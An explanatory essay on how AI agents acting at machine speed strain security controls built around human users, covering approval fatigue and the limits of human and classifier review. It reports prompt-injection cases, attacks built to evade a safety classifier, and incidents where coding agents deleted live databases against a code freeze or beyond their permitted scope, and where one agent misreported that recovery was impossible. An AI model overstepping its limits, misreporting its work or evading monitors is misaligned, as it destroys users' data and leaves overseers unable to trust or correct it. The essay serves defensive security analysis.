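# AI agents at machine speed and the security assumptions built around human users

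## Where did security controls rely on a human being?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to take in and produce text) repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Companies use agents to write software, browse the web, answer customers and install updates. Agents often work at machine speed, meaning faster than a person can read, judge and interrupt each step. Many everyday security controls, from the login screen to the second signature on a payment, predate agents and developed in offices where employees did the work and colleagues could see them doing it. Some of these controls depend on a human employee in ways nobody had to write down, because for decades one was always present.

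### What an agent does

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the American standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding". Scaffolding is ordinary software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, also includes memory and outside data sources. It notes that some agents can create other agents to handle parts of a task.

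An online shop might run a support agent with access to its support mailbox, customer database and refund service. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The scaffolding gives the model the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the customer's message. The model then produces a short piece of text naming a tool and the details to pass to it, in this case a database lookup for the customer's order. The model cannot open the database itself, so the scaffolding makes the call and adds the order, the price and the delivery date to the model's input. The model then chooses the next step, which might be a £35 refund, followed by an email to the customer. The work ends when the model names no further tool.

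*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. The shop's agent used a retrieval tool for the database lookup and execution tools for the refund and the outgoing mail. The shop's code doesn't specify this sequence of calls, and a different complaint would have produced a different one. The model also receives the shop's instructions and the stranger's letter as text in the same input. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material the model reads and the model treats it as an instruction.

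### The vocabulary of access control

A threat model specifies what is protected, from whom, through which entry points, and which parts are trusted. The shop needs to protect its money and its customers' records. The entry points include the mailbox and every tool that returns text from outside. The shop trusts its database software and its own instructions. Kim and colleagues sort attackers by what they can reach: an outsider who can only plant material that the agent may later retrieve, a user who can write to the agent directly, and an insider who can alter its model or memory. At a support desk, the outsider and the user are hard to tell apart because anyone with an email address can write in.

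A principal is a person, program or agent to which a system grants permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that is still a standard reference, calls the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system", because a record of who did what can't distinguish between actors that share a principal. A credential, such as a password, key or digital token, is what a principal presents to prove its identity. Authentication is checking that proof, and authorisation is granting the principal access to particular things. When the support agent requests a refund, the refund service authenticates the caller from its credential and then checks whether that caller has authority to pay refunds.

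Which principal an agent acts as depends on how the organization has set it up. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that developers make each agent a distinct principal with its own keys, but organizations do not always do so. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on security inside large companies, describes agents that hold all the permissions of the employee they work for, which are often more than the employee needs.

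Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough for people to inspect it line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object for authority.
- Open design: let the security rest on keys or passwords, never on an attacker's ignorance of how the mechanism works.
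- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, so that no single accident, deception or betrayal is enough.
- Least privilege: give every program and every user only the permissions the job requires.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, because each shared part is a possible path between them.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection so easy to use that people apply it correctly out of habit.

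*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the second of these with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder added two ideas from physical security to the eight principles, though they thought these applied imperfectly to computers. Work factor compares the resources needed to break a mechanism with those an attacker has. Compromise recording means making sure that a break-in leaves a trace. If a flimsy cabinet has an unbreakable padlock, for example, a thief has to damage the cabinet to open it.

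Of the eight principles, only psychological acceptability is plainly about human beings, and least privilege applies to programs as well as users. Most of the dependence on people comes from the controls that organisations built on these principles, and from the assumptions behind those controls.

### What people contributed

Security controls relied partly on people being slow. After an employee logs in each morning, the system accepts whatever that employee's permissions allow until the session ends. The session does not limit how many records the employee opens, but manual speed and working hours do. *AI agents work faster and fail harder* (2025), a TechSpective column, observes without measurements that users log in, finish their tasks and log off, and that they make mistakes slowly enough for controls to catch up. In an older example, most of a four-letter password's protection came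 from the time needed to type guesses. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that such a password might be adequate against an attacker typing each guess at a terminal, but a minor barrier against a computer making a million guesses a second. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. At one guess every five seconds, a person would need about 26 days without sleep to try them all, while the computer would need less than half a second.

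Security controls also relied on people to distinguish content from orders when they read. A support clerk who opens a letter saying "send me your customer list" understands that a stranger wants the list, not that the shop has ordered its release. Offices rely on this judgment whenever they let the public write to staff who have sensitive access. They rely on it more deliberately in the call-back rule, which requires a clerk who receives a supplier's new bank details by mail to phone the number already on file before paying. The rule works only if the clerk treats the mail as a claim to be checked. People were never perfect at this, and fraudsters have long profited from clerks who followed instructions in fraudulent letters. The Australian Signals Directorate describes how an AI agent can fail in the same way, when instructions in a phishing email lead a mail-monitoring agent to download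 malicious software.

Some controls relied on a human approver. Under dual sign-off, which security engineers call multi-party authorisation, one employee requests a payment or a change and another must agree before it happens. Saltzer and Schroeder described a general form of this, the "prescript", a rule the system applies before allowing an access or a change of permissions. The rule might impose a one-day cooling-off period, or hold the change until another principal attempts the same one. Their glossary gives the purpose as "an opportunity for human judgment". But the system checks only for another principal, so two agents with separate accounts would satisfy the rule without any human judgment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, concludes that handing an action to one agent and its review to another gives weaker guarantees than using two people. A likely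 reason, though the agenda's argument does not depend on it, is that two agents running on the same model may misread the same document in the same way.

"Human in the loop" describes an arrangement in which an action waits until a person approves it. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* uses the phrase more broadly, for any AI system that includes human feedback or intervention, even if no one's permission is needed. For security, the waiting is the important part. If the shop holds every refund above £200 until a supervisor agrees, a person is in the loop only for those refunds.

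Last, security controls relied on people to notice trouble and stop it. In alert triage, monitoring software flags unusual events, and an analyst decides which are real and what to disconnect. Compromise recording has always needed someone in this position too. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is a system that tells each file's owner when the file was last used, which helps only if the owner checks the date and realizes that someone else used it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that many security systems implicitly rely on people to notice anomalies, challenge recommendations, interpret dashboards and step in when automation misbehaves. For agents, the corresponding arrangement is called human on the loop, in which the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. At the shop, the agent would pay refunds without asking, and a supervisor with a live list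 of payments could suspend it. If the supervisor reacted too slowly, a payment would go through, whereas mandatory approval would hold it until someone responded. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both live interruption and mandatory approval, but also warns that agents can outpace human monitoring.

Deterrence backed up all of these controls. An employee who copies the customer list risks dismissal and perhaps prosecution, and knows that the log records their name. Saltzer and Schroeder use the stamp on a "Top Secret" document as their example of a constraint that follows information after its release. The stamp gives notice of the restriction, and the threat of severe penalties discourages people from breaking it, though nothing physically stops them. Deterrence did little against a distant thief with a stolen password, but it restrained people with legitimate access. A shop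 cannot dismiss or prosecute its AI support agent, but it can hold accountable whoever chose to deploy it. In its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to set out in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. The same guidance describes how hard it is to trace a bad payment to its cause when several agents each made part of the decision and the logs are fragmented. If an agent has been working under an employee's account, the log may name that employee even though they did not make the decision.

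### Software that already ran alone

A serious objection to this account is that software ran without people long before agents. Payroll programs pay thousands of salaries overnight and backup jobs read every file a company owns, without being limited by how fast a person can type. The founders of the field also didn't assume that every program was trustworthy. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder attributed the interest in controls that individual users cannot relax less to disloyal staff than to programs bought from outside suppliers, which buyers could not fully audit and therefore had to confine. Security teams also deliberately let some defences act without waiting for human approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists responses that cannot wait for a person, such as slowing a burst of login attempts with stolen passwords or cutting off a machine that is sending data out. It proposes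 that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the defensive system may take and within what bounds, and that the organisation must be able to reverse those actions within a time it can tolerate.

The objection that unattended software is nothing new is correct, and it weakens some of the broader current claims. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues that traditional defences assume people can model, constrain and verify behaviour through predefined policies. That is broadly true of many products, but confinement exists for programs whose behaviour nobody has verified.

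The objection doesn't account for where the steps come from. A conventional refund program might pay back the price if the customer returned the item within thirty days. A developer wrote that rule and a colleague could read it before the program ran, so human judgment covered the steps themselves, and the program applies them the same way to every customer. Kim and colleagues write that traditional software follows largely pre-programmed workflows, while an agent can decide its workflow at run time, according to the task and whatever it has just read. A reviewer of the support agent's code can see the loop, the tools and the instructions, but not the sequence of calls the agent will make. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions, so a successful test run is weaker evidence than it would be for the refund program. When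 a conventional program surprises its owners, the cause is a defect that someone can find in the code and repair, whereas the shop bought the agent to choose steps that nobody had listed.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, an industry preprint, Tallam (2026) points out that existing policy engines (the programs that decide authorisation questions) judge one request from one principal at a time. An agent may have permission to read a confidential record and to send outside mail, and each request passes, although the two in succession amount to a leak. The same permissions would be less dangerous in a payroll program, because a reviewer could read its code to check whether the record ever reaches the mail.

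The difference is one of degree. Kim and colleagues place systems on a scale from simple chatbots, through workflows fixed by a developer, to workflows the model defines as it runs. A shop can fix the sequence in code (look up the order, check the date, pay or refuse) and use the model only to word the reply. That system is close to a conventional program, and the shop can review it like one. But complaints seldom arrive in the form a developer planned for, so shops have a reason to let the model decide more of the workflow.

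## How much did human slowness limit the damage?

Containment time is the time from the first harmful action until no further harmful action is possible. It covers noticing the trouble, finding its source and shutting it off. If harmful actions come at a steady rate, a simple formula gives their number:

harmful actions = action rate × containment time, up to the number of things within reach

Suppose an employee or an AI agent at the online shop's support desk starts overwriting customers' delivery addresses with wrong ones, and the shop takes 30 minutes to notice and stop it. An employee making two changes a minute would spoil 60 addresses in that time, while an agent making five changes a second would spoil 9,000. To hold the agent to 60, the shop would have to stop it within 12 seconds or limit it to the employee's pace of two changes a minute.

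The rate of five records a second is an assumption, and it is far lower than the "thousands of actions per second" that TechSpective mentions without a measurement. A language model often needs a second or more to choose each tool call, so an agent reaches high rates by making several calls at once or by writing a script that loops through the records. Employees can write scripts too, so the figure of two records a minute applies only to a person working by hand.

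Reach can matter more than either of the other two quantities. If the shop has only 1,000 customers, the agent spoils every address in 200 seconds, while the employee would need more than eight hours. Cutting the containment time from 30 minutes to ten would then spare 40 of the employee's 60 addresses and none of the agent's. To limit the agent's damage, the shop would have to respond in under 200 seconds.

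### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a trading program with no AI in it lost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings and agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013).

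Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, and on the eighth server it still did. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders and did not stop when the customers' orders were filled. It produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

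Knight Capital averaged almost 1,500 trades a second and lost about $115 on each. A clerk entering two wrong orders a minute would have made 90 in the same 45 minutes. At the same average loss, they would have cost a little over $10,000, though this ignores how much the volume of Knight's orders moved prices.

Knight's senior staff quickly noticed a large position building up in one account as the market opened. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails naming a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

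Knight spent most of the 45 minutes finding the fault, while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused Power Peg to start on those as well. The action rate rose during the response, and a formula that assumes a steady rate does not account for this increase. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

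### How fast intruders move and how long defenders take

Companies take far longer than 45 minutes to deal with most break-ins. The best current figures come from firms that investigate them. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes after first access to move to another part of the victim's network. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which draws on more than 750 incidents, gives 72 minutes from first access to the removal of data "in the fastest cases". These are the fastest quarter of intrusions, and the figure a year earlier was 285 minutes, according to the company's announcement, carried in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026).

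Some attackers can steal data without first breaking out to other systems. In one case in CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), a criminal group took over an employee's account through a fraudulent phone call and was stealing data in under five minutes, because the account already had access to the online services where the data was stored.

On the defenders' side, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median intruder in 2025 had been inside for 14 days before anyone detected the break-in, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. IBM's annual survey gives a longer figure because it adds the time to contain a breach and reports a mean, which a few very long cases can pull upward. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), IBM found an average of 247 days,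 with 183 to identify the breach and 64 to contain it. The law firm Alston & Bird says the survey covered 602 organisations with incidents between March 2025 and February 2026.

The delay often occurs even when the evidence is available. Palo Alto Networks found that in many cases the signs were already in the logs, but the victims' security teams had to piece them together from unconnected systems during the attack.

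Not all of this is the effect of AI. The most dramatic change in Mandiant's data is in the median time between one criminal group breaking in and another taking over the access, which fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher says this happened because the groups now cooperate differently, with the first group installing the second group's tools during the break-in. He adds that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year breaches became the direct result of AI. All four companies also sell security products or services, and Mandiant's and Palo Alto's cases are ones in which somebody called for help.

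These figures also don't measure agents that make mistakes on their own. Intruders try to stay hidden, but a company will usually notice quite soon if an agent deletes its database. It is more plausible that less obvious damage, such as occasional wrong addresses, would go unnoticed for two weeks.

Over a fortnight, human slowness offers little protection. An employee making two wrong changes a minute, eight hours a day for ten working days, makes 9,600. An agent running around the clock at five a second makes about six million. In a shop with 1,000 customers, either would have spoiled every record well before the fortnight ended. Slowness limited the damage mainly where somebody noticed within minutes or hours, or where the store of data was very large. Well-run organisations, whose staff used to catch problems the same morning, therefore probably lose the most from the change of speed.

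### When one action does all the damage

The formula's worst fault is that it weights every action equally. A person or an agent can delete a whole database with a single command.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reconstructs the events from his posts. He was delighted with the tool on 12 July, but on 18 July he complained that it was inventing data and reports to cover up faults. He then found that, nine days into the project, the agent had deleted his live database, even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change without his permission. SaaStr says it lost 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

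Lemkin recovered the data using Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, even though the agent had told him it could not restore the database. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory documentation already said that rollbacks reverse database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating test and live databases. The Register reports that on 20 July the agent broke another freeze, seconds after Lemkin had posted that freezes could not be enforced.

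How long the deletion took is uncertain. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", but the same agent was wrong about the rollback. The security company Okta nevertheless attributes the damage to speed, describing an agent that ran thousands of commands a minute, too fast for anyone to step in. Okta based its figure of 5,000 operations a minute on the usage limits that AI providers publish, and The Register and Fortune report no such rate. Lemkin also seems to have been away at the time, since he wrote that the database disappeared "between my last session and now". A slower deletion would have helped only if it had still been running when he came back.

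The duration is more certain in a case from April 2026. Jer Crane's company PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its attached backups with one request to the hosting provider, Railway, and that "It took 9 seconds." The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* explains that the agent had run into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found. The article warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data, although The Verge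 says the data was eventually recovered.

The 12-second containment in the worked example would have come three seconds too late for PocketOS. A person holding the same token could have sent the same request, and Railway would have carried it out just as fast. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* lists the conditions Crane blamed: the provider asked for no confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the data, and the token worked outside the test environment the agent was supposed to stay in. If the token had been unable to delete live storage, the agent's speed would have made no difference. A person might have hesitated before sending the request, but that is a matter of checking the action beforehand.

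### Does a faster cycle leave less time for checking?

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, and Barath Raghavan argue that speed works against such checks. Their essay *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, on the blog Schneier on Security, starts from the cycle that US Air Force colonel John Boyd described for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act. A pilot who completes the cycle faster than the enemy has the advantage. An agent runs the same cycle, and they write that "the faster the loop, the less time for verification". An attacker may have written the web pages and documents the agent observes, so a faster agent may only arrive sooner at the action the attacker wanted.

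Schneier and Raghavan argue that an agent can have only two of three properties: it can be fast, smart or secure. An agent that is fast and smart cannot verify its inputs. One that is smart and secure has to check everything slowly, "because AI itself can't be used for this". One that is secure and fast has to use a model with limited abilities. The argument depends on the claim that AI can't do the checking, which they defend by saying that an AI checker relies on the same corruptible mechanism as the agent it checks.

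Faster actions make verification harder only if the verifier is slow, and many verifiers are programs. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking, among other controls, one that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. This comparison only requires counting, which a computer can do for every order. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customers' orders were filled, but the information never reached the router. If checking each action takes a twentieth of a second, an agent slows from five actions a second to four, which is still 120 times the employee's pace.

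These fast checks work for any rule a person can write beforehand, such as one about a count, an amount or a destination, or a ban on deleting live storage. They don't require a weaker model, because the limited program can run alongside a capable one and block its requests. To that extent, the choice of two out of three is too strict. One reader of the essay made the related point that a theorem prover can verify that code does what a programmer has specified.

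Rules are little help in deciding whether a kettle really arrived broken, or whether a supplier really sent the new bank details. Something has to read the letter and judge it, and in these cases the objection to AI checkers is a serious one. Another reader replied that a system can be more reliable than its parts, since shops and hospitals run well enough on fallible people. That is true if the parts fail independently, but two copies of a model that read the same hostile letter may well make the same mistake.

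Security companies use AI to check for intrusions. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes automated systems that sort more than 14 million possible signs of intrusion a day, a volume the company calls unfeasible for manual review. Human analysts then decide what deserves investigation. This process produces about 36,000 warnings to customers each year. Agents are adding to the load because their activity now triggers such signs at 2.5 times the rate of human activity. The report gives no figure for the intrusions these systems miss, and much of the checking happens after the event.

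Missed errors matter more at an agent's pace. A checker that stops 99 percent of the agent's 9,000 wrong addresses still lets 90 through, more than the 60 an unchecked employee would have gotten wrong. The missed errors will probably also resemble one another, since a checker that passes one wrong change tends to pass others like it.

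## Can a person still review what an agent does?

Suppose the online shop runs 20 agents, and each asks a person for permission 30 times an hour. That makes 600 requests an hour, which take five hours to review at 30 seconds each. The shop would need five reviewers doing nothing else, and probably more, because requests arrive in bursts. One reviewer can review 120 requests an hour, which is enough for four agents. If one reviewer covers all 20 agents, either 480 requests an hour go unanswered or the reviewer spends six seconds on each.

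Thirty seconds is a fair estimate for someone who looks at the evidence. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused actions that an agent proposed. The median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt that briefly described the next action, and 39 seconds with a full log of what the agent had already done. People decided faster in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Those who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Even at that pace, one reviewer would need 79 minutes for each hour's requests.

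A single user of a coding agent can face a similar volume. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) when the company announced a new permission system, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, describes users who would have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session unless they let the agent act without asking. Failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (a few involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

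### Approving almost everything

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate. Much of the data on it comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can leave it running unattended. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company took it as a sign that many users were clicking through by reflex.

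A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve too. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of carelessness, or at least of impatience. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with permission checks switched off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some of those users may have been working on an isolated test machine, where skipping the checks is reasonable.

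Some developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve its actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so code review would not catch it. Awareness of the danger didn't seem to help, because developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. However, the sample was not representative, and heavy users may see more prompts and hear of more incidents, which could explain the difference.

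Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people checked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time available and the consequences of the action. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. If a tool offers to stop asking after the tenth approval, a tired user could accept and give the agent standing permission.

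### One dangerous command among many

To test attention directly, Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a second model judges whether each action is safe in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

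Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline fits approval fatigue, but testers missed about five in six commands even at the start, so fatigue explains only a small part of their misses. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

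Anthropic was testing its own product, and the set-up may have favoured it. The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer responsible for a live database. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so a real reviewer facing subtler ones might do no better.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Those 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so people had caught at least some of them. In most of the misses Anthropic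 examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found further gaps. It created attacks specifically to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic made improvements and 7% afterwards. Evidence from ordinary use also favours auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

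Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on the classifier. It also said that replacing careful review of every action with the classifier's earlier version was "arguably a regression."

### When one request in a thousand is dangerous

Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 9,990, an approval rate of 99.9%. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 300 requests, which might include all 10 dangerous ones or none of them.

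The table below applies the rates from the two experiments to these 10,000 requests. The last row is for volunteers who could see a statement of what the action would do, assembled from a record of the agent's earlier steps.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests caught, out of 10 | Safe requests refused, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1.4 | not reported |
| Anthropic's classifier | 8.9 | 40 |
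| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, ordinary prompt | 4.5 | 833 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, assembled evidence | 7.6 | 1,415 |

The requests differed between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. The classifier's 40 false alarms are based on the earlier version's rate. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were malicious, which gave the volunteers good reason to be suspicious. In ordinary work they would probably refuse far fewer requests, both malicious and harmless.

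When danger is this rare, even a good reviewer blocks more safe actions than dangerous ones. Fewer than one in five of the classifier's blocks would be correct. For the better-informed volunteers, only about one refusal in 190 would be correct, and a reviewer who was wrong that often would soon have a reason to start approving actions.

False alarms take up less of a person's time when a program handles them. In Anthropic's system, a block goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. If the shop had a person check all 49 blocked requests instead, at 30 seconds each, the work would take about 25 minutes. That person would never see the one dangerous request that the classifier missed, because it wasn't blocked. Reviewing all 10,000 requests would take 83 hours.

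### Why attention fails

Reviewing permission prompts takes vigilance, the ability to stay alert for a rare event. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and someone answering an agent's prompts usually has other work to do. They also cite evidence that people pay less attention to security warnings that are repeated over time. Hossain and colleagues cite a field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in which people tended to accept consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate without considering them. But Hossain and colleagues also cite a large study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt (2013), which found that a warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design. The poor results for today's prompts may therefore be due as much to the prompts' design as to the people answering them.

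Even an attentive reviewer can be subject to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion over one's own judgment. *The Authority Gap*, a commentary from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, argues, using an example from aerospace and defence, that a company's security strategy has already failed if it depends on a person spotting a deviation of 0.05 mm in a 10,000-line agent log. According to research reviewed by Hossain and colleagues, an agent's explanations can increase over-reliance unless they make its conclusion easier to check. One interface that helped people find errors in agents' records faster also gave them false confidence.

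Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that fatigue is the whole problem and that asking people less often would solve it. Seven of the 18 actions in the experiment went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of participants decided on all 18 actions. For another group, a model let eight ordinary actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. The second group saw fewer prompts but approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the first. However, 18 decisions are probably too few to tire anybody, and someone who approves an unrequested $12 travel insurance policy may want it.

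### What the reviewer can see

Even an alert reviewer can lack the information needed to judge a request. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

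The reviewer could ask the agent what is in the file, but the planted instructions may also affect the answer. A reviewer who has only the agent's account can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is true. To check that, they need another source, such as the file itself, the database's own log or a phone call to the supplier. Lemkin, for example, disproved the Replit agent's claim about the rollback by trying it.

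Anthropic designed its classifier on the same reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's messages or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, adding the omitted material made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. Without it, however, the classifier sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the job number might have come from a real search, or the agent might have invented it.

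Hossain and colleagues measured how much independent evidence helps people judge requests. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20, and each volunteer decided whether to approve six harmful and six legitimate requests. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the harmful requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%. Adding the user's original restriction and a full log recorded outside the agent reduced it to 32.5%. In the fourth group, the interface combined the relevant facts from that log into a statement of the action's effect, and volunteers approved 24%.

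Most of the improvement came from having the evidence at all. The difference between the last two groups was small enough to be due to chance. Each group approved seven of the 30 harmful requests that depended on several earlier steps. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 92% with the ordinary prompt to 86% with the assembled evidence.

Better evidence also takes longer to read. The median decision with the assembled evidence took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. At that pace, the shop's 600 requests would take five and a half hours to review. Solving the information problem for every request would make the capacity problem worse, so a company has to decide which requests a person should review.

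### Plans and finished work

Claude Code sometimes asks the user to approve a plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan covers the whole job and the user can compare it with what they wanted, which is much harder to do with a single shell command. People can also judge finished work. For example, the maintainer of a software project can reject code that an agent submits.

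The 39% figure suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they find the dangerous parts. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and overlook a step that deletes customer data. An agent may also deviate from its plan after reading something new, so the plan protects the user only if other software enforces it. Some systems lock the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, which can also reduce the number of approval requests.

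Rejecting a plan has one advantage over refusing a command. After a user refuses one command, an agent may try another with the same effect, because the refusal did not show that the user objected to the effect itself. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out an approach.

### Should a person approve high-impact actions?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want a person's approval before an agent takes any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also want any request to delete logs held until a person has reviewed it. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

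This approach makes most sense for damage that nobody can undo. Reviewing the outcome afterwards is no substitute when the backups are deleted along with the data, as happened at PocketOS. A required approval would have given Crane or a colleague a chance to ask why the agent wanted to delete a storage volume. Such requests should also be rare enough for a reviewer to investigate each one without tiring.

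How often an agent needs approval depends on how the company defines the actions that require it. An agent that browses the web or answers customers sends data out of the network all day. If every message needs approval, the company is back to hundreds of requests an hour. A narrower rule, such as requiring approval only when customer records go to a new address, would keep the number manageable.

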